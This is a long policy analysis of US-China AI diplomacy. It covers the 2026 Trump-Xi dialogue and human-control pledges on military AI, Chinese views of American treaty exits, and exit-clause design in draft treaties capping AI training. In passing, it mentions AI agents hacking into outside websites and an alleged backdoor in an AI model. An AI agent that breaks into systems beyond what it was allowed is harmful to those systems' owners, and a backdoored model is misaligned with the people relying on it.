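Trump dropped much of Biden's AI policy but revived the AI dialogue with China. He and Xi agreed to it in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place that September in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng were holding trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Including AI in the trade talks puts it before senior negotiators who meet often, but it also means a trade dispute could interrupt the dialogue.

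At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) nonetheless describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

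If foreign AI agents attacked one government's systems, much as OpenAI agents hacked into outside websites, the channel could help that government quickly learn whether the other had ordered the attack. But the two governments first have to settle what counts as an incident and who answers the call, questions that an investor raises in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A Chinese commentary, Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, called for the November talks to set deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report. In mid-November the channel was not yet operating, and communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

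### Shenzhen and the promise of human control

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that earlier that day Trump had told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us". The two statements are consistent if Trump objects to international bodies but not to a deal with China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails", but it is unclear whether either government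 used that phrase.

Bessent was more specific, but he described the agreement in three ways in one interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version would require a person to take part in every decision to fire, while the third would let a general approve an offensive and leave the choice of targets to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question of which decisions need a human, and points out that the American government has not answered it.

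The Chinese government has not confirmed any of the three. Its account of the meeting called for keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xi may have accepted a general principle that Bessent described as a rule.

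Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise was better documented because both governments included it in their published accounts, so each could quote the other's words, but it too was only a political commitment.

The two promises are some evidence of continuity. Trump and Biden disagreed about much of AI policy, but each endorsed human control over the gravest military decisions, two years apart. Congress also supports human control over nuclear weapons. The defence law it passed in December 2024 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

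But the nuclear promise was easy to keep, since neither government wanted a computer to start a nuclear war and neither gave up a weapon. A strict version of the Shenzhen promise would be harder to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. A commander who had to wait for human approval would lose some of that speed. The loosest version would restrict almost nothing, so a successor would have little reason to abandon it. Continuity on such undemanding promises is weak evidence that a future president would keep a demanding limit on training AI systems.

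Each government would also struggle to tell whether the other was keeping the Shenzhen promise. Satellites could count missile silos under SALT II, but they cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### How long the new promises might last

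According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant it warmly, but it also fairly describes the weakness in these agreements. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from another. His friendship with Xi cannot bind the next president, just as Biden's assurance to Iran in 2021 could not.

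Three days before the meeting, the Trump administration had announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China. Beijing threatened countermeasures but left the chips out of its account of the summit. The restrictions did not break any AI agreement the two governments had announced, because none covered chips. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Keeping the two separate helps the talks continue, but it also leaves out the chips and computing power that a serious limit on AI would have to cover.

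American chip policy has changed several times under Trump alone. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip designed to satisfy earlier export rules. It allowed them again that summer, and in December Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200. After Shenzhen he said that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it no chips at all. If China agreed to limit its AI development in return for access to chips, it would have to worry that the United States might reverse its policy between elections as well as after them.

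The Republicans' losses in the November 2026 midterm elections do not directly threaten the understandings with China, since Congress never voted on them. Democratic gains could even increase support in Congress for limits on AI. Yassamin Ansari, the Democratic representative who promised an American return to the Paris climate agreement, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA, though one member does not speak for her party. It is less clear whether Democratic gains would increase support for a deal with China. A Chinese scholar quoted by The Straits Times feared renewed anti-China sentiment in Washington, partly because the head of Nvidia had resigned over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy.

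The follow-up has been slow. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, says the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session of the AI dialogue, but it is unclear whether the session took place. As of 3 December, Trump and Xi were still due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at that month's G20 summit in Miami, which would give them a chance to put the Shenzhen promises in writing. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that even a memorandum on preventing accidents between the two armed forces was progressing slowly, amid differing views within the American administration.

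### China's refusals on military AI

China has also turned down commitments on military AI. At the first international summit on military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a general call for responsible use. The United States also launched its own declaration there, with more detailed principles. More than 50 countries joined it, but China did not. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States, backed a "blueprint for action", but China declined. Only two months later, Xi agreed with Biden on human control of nuclear weapons.

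The third summit met in Spain in February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed its declaration, and this time both the United States and China refused. The American refusal came after a change of president. China endorsed the first text and refused the next two, and Xi was in power for all three decisions.

None of these documents was binding, and a country that declines to sign one breaks no promise. China may have preferred to negotiate in the United Nations, or directly with Washington, rather than join texts that American allies had drafted. But because it refused to sign, it has made few promises on military AI that others could use to judge its reliability.

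## What Chinese officials and scholars say about American reliability

Chinese officials have criticised several American exits, some much more strongly than others. Foreign ministry statements and government white papers carry the most authority because they commit the government, but officials word them to suit an audience. State newspapers can be blunter, since the government can disown an editorial. Scholars give fuller reasons, and some advise officials, but most work for state universities or institutes and have to stay within political limits.

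### Official statements

*Chinese Attitudes Toward the U.S. Withdrawal From the Paris Climate Accords* (Swaine, 2017) separates statements by Chinese leaders and the foreign ministry from less authoritative ones by newspapers and scholars. Swaine was then at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In 2016 the Chinese government called climate cooperation "a pillar" of its relationship with the United States. After Trump announced the first US exit from the Paris Agreement, Chinese officials avoided criticising him directly and said that China would carry out the agreement "however the other countries may change".

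Swaine thought they were cautious because Xi Jinping was cultivating good relations with Trump, and because Beijing hoped that Trump "or his successor" would reverse the decision. If so, the prospect of an American election gave China a reason to wait as well as a reason to doubt American promises.

Officials were nearly as mild about the Iran deal. The day after the United States left it, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China "regrets" the decision and asked all parties to carry out the deal in good faith (Iran Watch's *Chinese Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's at a Press Conference (Excerpts)*, 2018). A year later he said that the United States had "further aggravated" tensions (The Times of Israel's *China says US aggravated Iran tensions*). A 2019 Chinese defence white paper said only that the Iranian issue had "taken an unexpected turn". The Federation of American Scientists'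 *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* interprets this as a veiled criticism of Trump.

The clearest official complaint about a change of president concerned Cuba, which Trump had just put back on the American terrorism list, rather than an international agreement. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said that the United States had treated the listing as "something to be toyed with", and that this made people question its credibility (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 21, 2025*). When reporters then asked about the exits from the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization, he did not mention credibility again.

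A year later, when Trump ordered withdrawals from 66 international bodies, another spokeswoman replied that it was "not the first time", in the ministry's own translation (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on January 8, 2026*). In the state broadcaster's sharper version, such withdrawals were "no longer news" (CCTV+, *China affirms support for UN following US withdrawal from 66 int'l organizations*, 2026).

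The strongest official language is about missiles. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office complained that "a certain country" had "severely undermined strategic mutual trust" by withdrawing from the ABM and INF treaties and developing global missile defences.

China belonged to neither the ABM Treaty nor the INF Treaty, but leaving them freed the United States to build defences and deploy missiles that could threaten Chinese forces. China was a party to the Iran deal, which the United States left while inspectors were still reporting Iranian compliance, so that exit would be a better example of an unreliable partner. Yet the white paper's passage on Iran mentions China's help in concluding the deal but not the American exit. Beijing seems to object most to exits that hurt its own security, whether or not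 the United States had promised it anything.

### State media and commentators

Chinese commentators have been more willing to connect exits with American domestic politics. Swaine found that the division among American leaders over climate change had already alarmed some of them during the 2016 campaign. After the Paris exit, an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* said Trump cared only about things that would affect his supporters at home, so China should not expect to persuade him. But Swaine found more disappointment than anger, and one energy economist had predicted that an American exit would be mostly symbolic.

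Wu (2021), in *'Blackmailing' China on climate action won't work (Part II)*, came closest to the complaint about elections. Wu, who ran a Chinese environmental association, argued on the website of the state broadcaster CGTN that the damage from the first US exit from the Paris Agreement could last even though Biden had rejoined, and that divided American politics added "more uncertainty and unpredictability". Wu was writing about a visit to Shanghai by Biden's climate envoy, and used the American record to argue that China did not have to applaud the United States for returning. Wu's doubt may have been sincere, but expressing it was also useful in a negotiation.

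The second Paris exit brought similar comments. China Daily's headline, *Climate pact withdrawal breaks trust in US* (2025), went further than the foreign ministry had the day before. In *Braced for impact*, Liu (2026), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote that American conduct was "eroding the trust and confidence" that climate cooperation needs, but also blamed American tariffs on solar panels and called the country's absence "temporary". An expert quoted in China Daily that month complained of open non-compliance instead, because Washington was ending its participation and funding even where treaties required it to continue.

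### What Chinese writers on AI say

None of these complaints was about AI. The best-known Chinese scholars who write in English about AI and the United States mostly give other reasons for distrust.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, described a "trust deficit" in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026). She traced it partly to the American decision to treat AI as a matter of national security and a race to be won. She wrote that many in China believe the United States is building an exclusive system of rules and alliances to contain their country. She did not mention treaty exits. She also described the American shift as structural and lasting, which is almost the opposite of complaining that American policy changes with every election.

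In her September 2026 article, Xiao blamed sanctions, export controls and competition between the two governments' international AI initiatives, again without mentioning elections or exits from agreements. She also criticised Beijing for not saying publicly what it wanted from the AI dialogue.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao did consider changes of government. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) took the fact that Biden and Trump had both agreed to engage with China on AI as a sign that Washington saw the need to do so whichever party was in power. The obstacles he named were the secrecy around nuclear weapons, the difficulty of verification and a lack of strategic trust. He published the article during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when Chinese scholars had good reason to sound encouraging.

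*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, summarises other Chinese views from the same week. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wanted reciprocal exchanges and said that China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". In the newsletter's summary, she does not mention the chance that the United States might later abandon those rules.

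The closest thing to an electoral explanation comes from Cai's research centre at Fudan University. Its *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that after Trump's inauguration in 2025 the second round of AI talks never reached the agenda, which left the dialogue "effectively at a standstill". This complaint about a change of administration concerns a series of meetings, not a broken agreement, and no second round had taken place under Biden either.

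China's 2025 white paper condemns American exits from agreements in its section on missiles. Its section on military AI objects to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" but does not mention those exits. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements on AI by Xi, other leaders and prominent scientists, and none of those it quotes mentions American exits. However, MIRI, an American institute that warns about the dangers of superintelligence, chose the statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had little reason to include complaints.

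There is little direct evidence that exits make China doubt American promises on AI. Chinese commentators say that exits have damaged trust on missiles and climate, but applying those complaints to AI is an inference. It may be sound, since a government that remembers the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty will probably also remember it when considering AI. The available evidence is also limited to a handful of articles, mostly written in English for foreign readers, which cannot show what Chinese scholars argue in Chinese or what officials say in private. Confidential interviews or anonymous surveys would be better evidence.

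### Trust before cooperation

Xiao argues that in Western thinking about security, governments build trust gradually through rules and transparency, while in Chinese diplomacy trust is more often a condition for cooperating at all. If she is right, China might be unwilling to begin any AI agreement with inspections and hope that trust follows. Past exits from agreements should also count heavily, because they would have damaged trust before the talks began.

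But China has accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention without first establishing strategic trust with every other party. By the government's own count, it had received 701 by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. Xiao herself recommends limited cooperation that does not depend on such trust, including exchanging information about AI accidents and keeping a channel open for crises. A government that wants to delay an agreement can also cite a lack of trust indefinitely.

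### Other explanations for the distrust

Chinese distrust could have several sources, with different implications for a treaty. The table shows whether each kind of doubt would shrink if the United States could somehow promise never to leave.

| Source of the doubt | Would a permanent American commitment help? |
|---|---|
| Fear that the United States will leave | Yes |
| Export controls | Only if the agreement also covered chips |
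| Suspicion that Washington wants to preserve its lead | No, since it could make the lead permanent |
| Fear that verification would serve espionage | No, since the inspections would continue too |
| Use of American unreliability as a talking point | No, since Beijing could find another complaint |

The Chinese texts most directly support the explanation based on export controls. Fudan's analysts call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of whether both sides are sincere about AI talks. They write that American rules from January 2026 let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips only if the American government received a share of the revenue and the chips passed through the United States for testing. Washington reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none when the analysts wrote that May. They attribute the delay partly to Beijing's reluctance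 to build important computing systems on a supply it sees as "unstable, uncontrollable or insecure".

That is also a complaint about reliability, since a supplier that keeps changing its rules is hard to depend on. But it concerns decisions that an American president can make and reverse with or without an election.

American officials have also given China reasons to suspect their motives. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that keeping that lead was "of utmost importance". A Chinese official might reasonably fear that a cap on AI development would freeze China in second place. A more durable treaty would keep it there longer, so the official might prefer one that China could leave.

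The evidence for fear of espionage is more indirect. Fudan's analysts say that the requirement to test chips in the United States raised Chinese concerns about tampering and "backdoors" (secret ways into a system). Xiao reports that a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using it. The government's white paper also insists that each country should decide for itself how open to be about its nuclear weapons. However, China may object mainly to being inspected by Americans. Its record on chemical inspections suggests that it can accept intrusive checks, at least when an international body carries them out under rules that apply to everyone.

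Finally, Chinese officials benefit from citing the American record of leaving agreements, because it makes China look steady to other countries and requires no concessions from Beijing. Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) points out that China accepts no limits on any particular weapons system in the same white paper that condemns American exits. Public statements alone cannot show what officials believe. They may believe the argument even though it is convenient, and they can also hide real doubts about American reliability, as they may have done in 2017 when they wanted good relations with Trump.

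### The American counter-charge

Many Americans think China is the unreliable partner. *China's Credibility Problem*, a 2019 opinion article in Defense One, listed four areas in which it said China had broken its promises.

- China had promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep the rule of law and a partly elected government for 50 years after 1997, but responded to protests there in ways that showed the promise was insincere.
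- Xi said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise its artificial islands in the South China Sea, and China then put missiles on them. It also rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it had ratified.
- Xi also said in 2015 that neither country would support the online theft of intellectual property. Private security firms reported violations within months, and American intelligence officials later confirmed them.
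- China joined the World Trade Organization but did not keep several of its commitments on subsidies, state-owned companies and other matters.

Unlike the American exits, these were all alleged breaches of promises that China still claimed to respect or of agreements that it remained in. Some were open, such as the missiles on the islands, which were visible to satellites, while others, such as the hacking, depended on secrecy.

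The charges vary in strength. The 2016 ruling is on the public record, although China denies that the tribunal had authority over it and the United States has never ratified the convention. The evidence on trade comes largely from the American government, which is a party to the dispute and has itself flouted World Trade Organization rules. Xi's two promises of 2015 were political commitments, like the Iran deal, so breaking them did not violate a treaty. Americans who excuse leaving the Iran deal because it was not legally binding can hardly hold Xi to a stricter standard.

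Critics of AI talks with China argue that Beijing has a history of being dishonest about arms control and will use the dialogue as cover for complaints about export controls, according to one contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* The contributor concedes that they may be right, and notes that foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation in 2024. The arguments about Chinese cheating and American exits share a weakness, because each government can use the other's record to excuse its own reluctance.

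### What real doubt would look like

Statements by Chinese officials and scholars prove little, so China's behaviour may be better evidence. Iran, which feared an American exit, asked for a guarantee, tried to keep its centrifuges in storage so that it could restart quickly, and later insisted that the United States act first. China has done some similar things, but most of them have other explanations.

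Hedging would be one sign that Beijing doubts American promises. Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in their home market in 2025, according to Fudan's analysts, and Beijing has been slow to rely on American chips. But export controls would make China want its own chips even if the United States had never left a treaty. China's nuclear build-up could also be a hedge. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that China's white paper gave only a limited explanation for the build-up, so the build-up cannot show what Beijing fears.

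A government worried that others will leave agreements might also insist on making them legally binding. China does so in some fields. It wants the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to make binding cuts, and has proposed treaties against weapons in space and on verifying the ban on biological weapons. These demands would suit China even if it trusted the United States completely, since the nuclear cuts would fall on other countries first. But in 2024 China told the other nuclear powers that it would accept either a treaty or a political statement on the first use of nuclear weapons. The white paper's section on military AI calls for a framework based on "broad consensus" and does not demand a treaty.

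Xi also agreed with Biden on human control of nuclear weapons eleven days after Trump had won the 2024 election. Xi's willingness to accept a promise from a departing president is some evidence that electoral turnover didn't worry him greatly, but it is weak evidence because the agreement required almost nothing of China and Xi lost little if Trump ignored it.

A third sign would be if China refused long-term limits but accepted short ones. China has declined to join nuclear arms talks, but it says this is because the United States and Russia have far more weapons and should reduce them first. That reason would apply equally to a one-year limit and a permanent one.

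Nobody has yet offered China a demanding limit on AI, so its response to one is unknown. If Chinese negotiators accepted a cap for two years but not for ten, or asked to keep idle data centres ready to restart, that would be good evidence that they feared an American exit. If they focused instead on access to chips, or on who would inspect the data centres, an American exit would probably not be their main concern.

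## Draft AI treaties and the design of exit clauses

A treaty's exit clause has to be loose enough that governments will join and strict enough that their partners can rely on them. Two published proposals for limiting AI development strike that balance very differently.

### What other treaties suggest

Few governments accept an agreement with no way out. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70% of the agreements she sampled. Only about 6% had no withdrawal clause, no time limit and no escape clause (a clause that lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation).

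*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined 86 agreements and linked their exit terms to the problem the parties were trying to solve. In an enforcement problem, each party would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. Agreements with this problem tended to have longer notice periods, which make it harder to gain by leaving suddenly. In a commitment problem, a government may later want to abandon a policy it prefers today. Koremenos and Nau argued that agreements with this problem were more likely to have long waiting periods, during which no party may leave. A Chinese-American limit on AI would face both problems, and the commitment problem would arise mainly from American elections.

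Strict exit terms do not necessarily deter countries from signing an agreement. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements, mainly using data from 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, perhaps because long notice protects a member from its partners' sudden withdrawal. But few agreements had such clauses, and states also favoured types of clause they had signed before, which may reflect their lawyers' habits. An extra year's notice is also a small burden under most environmental treaties but could be a heavy one under an AI limit.

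Governments want different terms with different partners. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit clauses of 2,536 investment treaties and measured how long each would bind a country that gave notice the day after ratifying it. Democracies that exported capital had longer binding periods with less democratic partners and accepted looser terms with democratic ones, which left them freer to change their own policies. An American negotiator might similarly want to bind China for longer than the United States, but the same clause normally applies to both.

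The right to leave matters most to a country that expects others to outvote it. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans model this in *Insuring the weak*. Suppose a weak state gains 5 from joining an organisation, and the majority can later change the rules to benefit itself at the weak state's expense. If the weak state cannot leave, the majority could take 8, so the weak state would do better never to join. If it can leave freely, the majority can take no more than 5 without driving the weak state out. In organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where members decided by majority or weighted vote than where they needed unanimity. China would therefore need an exit clause more in a large AI body full of American allies than in one where it held a veto.

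### Two proposals for limiting AI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods.

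Their draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the level at which Biden's executive order required companies to report. It would also restrict research and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could amend it only by consensus.

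The agreement would last indefinitely. A party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, the usual wording in arms control. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time, it would have to help the others certify that it could not develop or use dangerous AI after leaving. In particular, it would have to place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Council, or permanently disable them.

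A country that left the treaty would still face what the draft calls "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, other countries would first try measures such as sanctions. They could then sabotage its AI projects, seize chips or bomb data centres. The remaining parties would agree not to treat a measured attack of this kind as a provocation.

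Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions go beyond those they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses. The nearest comparison is perhaps the Energy Charter Treaty's twenty-year tail, which protects existing investments after a country withdraws, but it eventually ends. In *Strategized Exit*, Wu (2024) studied 473 investment treaties and argues that a long tail, although meant to constrain the host country, may benefit one whose reputation has improved. Presumably such a country finds it easier to leave because existing investors remain protected and have less reason to panic.

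Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a much looser agreement that also assumes a cap on the computing power used for training. The NATO countries and China would sign, some countries with weaker AI industries would stay outside, and no one could switch off another country's chips. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left binding limits to a protocol two years later. Finke would instead impose the limits immediately and settle later how to relax them.

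A party could also withdraw early because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free to respond by the time the outsider finished.

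This reasoning limits how long the notice period can be, to protect a member that needs to leave. The minimum would depend on how much notice the remaining members need to restart their own programmes, which the reasoning does not cover. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, so most of them required longer notice, though New START required only three months. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing leading AI systems.

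### A government elected to leave

Suppose the United States joins one of these agreements before the 2028 election, and the new president, who promised to leave it, gives notice on the first day in office.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Date of exit | 20 January 2030 | 20 May 2029 |
| Conditions before exit | Give up or disable large chip clusters | None beyond notice |
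| Position after exit | Still exposed to Protective Actions | Free to develop AI |

The requirement of extraordinary events would hardly delay a withdrawal, because the president could decide alone that they had occurred, as Bush did with the ABM Treaty. No federal election falls within either notice period, so American voters could not reverse the decision before it took effect.

Finke's agreement would give a government that opposed it a second way out. The agreement would end after five years unless the parties extended it, and any five-year period includes a presidential election. If the government in office did not want an extension, the agreement could expire, as New START did.

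The draft by Scher and colleagues looks much harder to leave, but a president could breach it by declaring withdrawal and ignoring the conditions. A lawful exit would leave the United States without large AI clusters and still exposed to attack. A president who wanted to leave in order to build more powerful AI would therefore have little reason to follow the rules, and would not hand over the chips needed to build it. China would then have to either attack data centres in a nuclear-armed country or resume its own AI development, and it would probably resume.

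The clause might work better against a smaller country that both the United States and China wanted to stop. Even that is uncertain. Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country announced its exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Council's rules would also help a departing superpower, because inspecting a suspected secret site requires the Council's consensus. The United States could therefore block an inspection during its notice year. China could still watch American data centres by satellite, since the draft forbids the parties to obstruct satellite monitoring.

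Such a treaty might never reach this test, because two thirds of the Senate would first have to approve a text that could allow China to bomb American data centres. A clause written to prevent withdrawal could easily stop the Senate from approving the treaty.

### How much AI could change during a notice period

METR, an American research group, measures AI systems by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they can complete. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) interpreted METR's data as showing that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double during Finke's notice period, grow about 2.8-fold in six months (the notice required by the ABM Treaty), and grow 8-fold in twelve. If an AI system could do an eight-hour task at the start of a year, its successor could do a 64-hour task by the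 end.

These figures assume unrestrained progress. Parties that respected the limits until an exit took effect would advance more slowly, so the 8-fold growth applies to a country outside the agreement, or perhaps one that cheated on a large scale. The ability to complete longer tasks also doesn't translate directly into military or economic power.

Finke notes that companies could still improve their algorithms and training data under a cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, which is one reason they would restrict research too. If algorithms kept improving under a cap, a country that left the treaty might advance very quickly once it could run them on many more chips.

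Unlike the rival in the repeated game described earlier, a real country may need months to restart after it receives notice. Suppose the departing country resumes at full speed on the day it exits, and its partner starts rebuilding on the day it receives notice. If the partner needs r months to rebuild and receives n months' notice, it resumes r − n months after the departing country. In that time, the departing country's systems improve by a factor of 2^((r − n)/4).

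| Months the partner needs to restart | Growth before it restarts, 4 months' notice | Growth before it restarts, 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | None |
| 8 | 2-fold | None |
| 12 | 4-fold | None |
| 18 | 11-fold | 2.8-fold |

Four months' notice is enough only if the partner can match the fastest data-centre construction on record. Finke reports that the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre, the largest kind, is 12 months. A partner that had kept its data centres idle but intact could restart much sooner. China might value permission to keep them intact more than several extra months of notice. Finke assumes that American AI is about seven months ahead of Chinese AI, so China would still be behind even if both countries resumed on the same day.

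A longer notice period would give voters time to reconsider, but it would have to last more than four years for the next president to be able to cancel a notice given on inauguration day. Doubling every four months for four years means 12 doublings, or growth of about 4,000-fold. The trend may well not last, but the possibility of such growth helps explain why no government would accept that delay while a country outside the agreement was developing AI freely.

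Careful timing could achieve some of the same effect with a shorter notice period. Huikuri and Shim describe investment treaties that a country can end only during a set window, and that renew automatically if nobody uses it. An AI treaty could open its window every fourth October, just before the American presidential election, and require four months' notice. If a president gave notice in October 2032, the withdrawal would take effect in February 2033, after the inauguration, so a successor who disagreed could cancel it. However, a president who took office in January 2029 wanting to leave would have to wait almost four years, and might stop complying instead. The treaty would also need an exception allowing earlier exit if another party cheated or an outsider caught up, and a determined president could try to stretch that exception.

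### Restrictions in domestic law

Requiring the legislature to approve an exit would make it harder for a president to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) refers to 39 countries whose legislatures must approve at least some exits. Moldova's constitution requires such approval for all treaties, while Estonia's requires it for certain kinds, including those that impose military obligations. Congress could set a similar requirement for an AI treaty, as it did for NATO in 2023.

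This would do little if the president's party controlled both houses and also wanted to leave. Congress could require a larger majority, but as with Harold Koh's "mirror image" rule, senators might be warier of approving the treaty, and courts might not enforce the requirement.

International law also leaves a gap, because under the Vienna Convention a notice of withdrawal signed by a head of state, head of government or foreign minister needs no further proof of authority. To close it, the treaty itself would have to say that an American notice is invalid without proof of a vote in Congress.

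Congress could also put the limits on AI training into an ordinary statute. A president who left the treaty would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law before companies could legally exceed the cap. Domestic obligations can outlast a treaty, as Helfer points out, and in this case that would benefit China. After Nauru withdrew from a 1976 agreement that allowed appeals from its supreme court to Australia's High Court, one commentator argued that Nauru's own law providing for those appeals remained in force.

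A statute would reassure China more than a president's word, but only if the government enforced it. A president could tell prosecutors to ignore violations, or move the restricted work to a military laboratory if the law covered only companies. The statute would also need to lapse if China left the agreement. Otherwise American companies might remain bound by a limit that no longer restrained their Chinese competitors.

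### Release, hostages and shared control

A treaty could automatically release the other parties when one leaves. This already happens in a two-party treaty, but if the United States left a treaty with many members, China would remain bound until it completed its own withdrawal. Automatic release would remove that delay and might discourage a president from leaving to get ahead. The treaty could go further and let the others start rebuilding their data centres as soon as they received notice, while the departing country had to wait.

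If one member's notice of withdrawal immediately released the others, a single exit could end the whole agreement. Anyone who thinks unrestrained AI could kill everyone would want the remaining members to keep their limits. Immediate release would also make it dangerous to give notice as a bargaining threat, as the United States did with the Universal Postal Union, because China might begin to rebuild before the United States had won any concessions.

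Physical controls would not depend on a future government's willingness to obey the law. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The owner would lose something immediately by leaving, just as Iran could not easily recover the uranium it had shipped to Russia. But the host would gain power over both sides, and its own elections might change its policy. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want sensitive work done in a building it could not defend.

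They also suggest that American and Chinese officials install switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Another suggestion is to build locks into new AI chips that would stop them working unless several countries kept renewing the chips' licences. Either method would give China what Iran sought from Biden, a guarantee that did not depend on the next president. Scher and colleagues left both out of their draft, which they say keeps to minimal deterrence.

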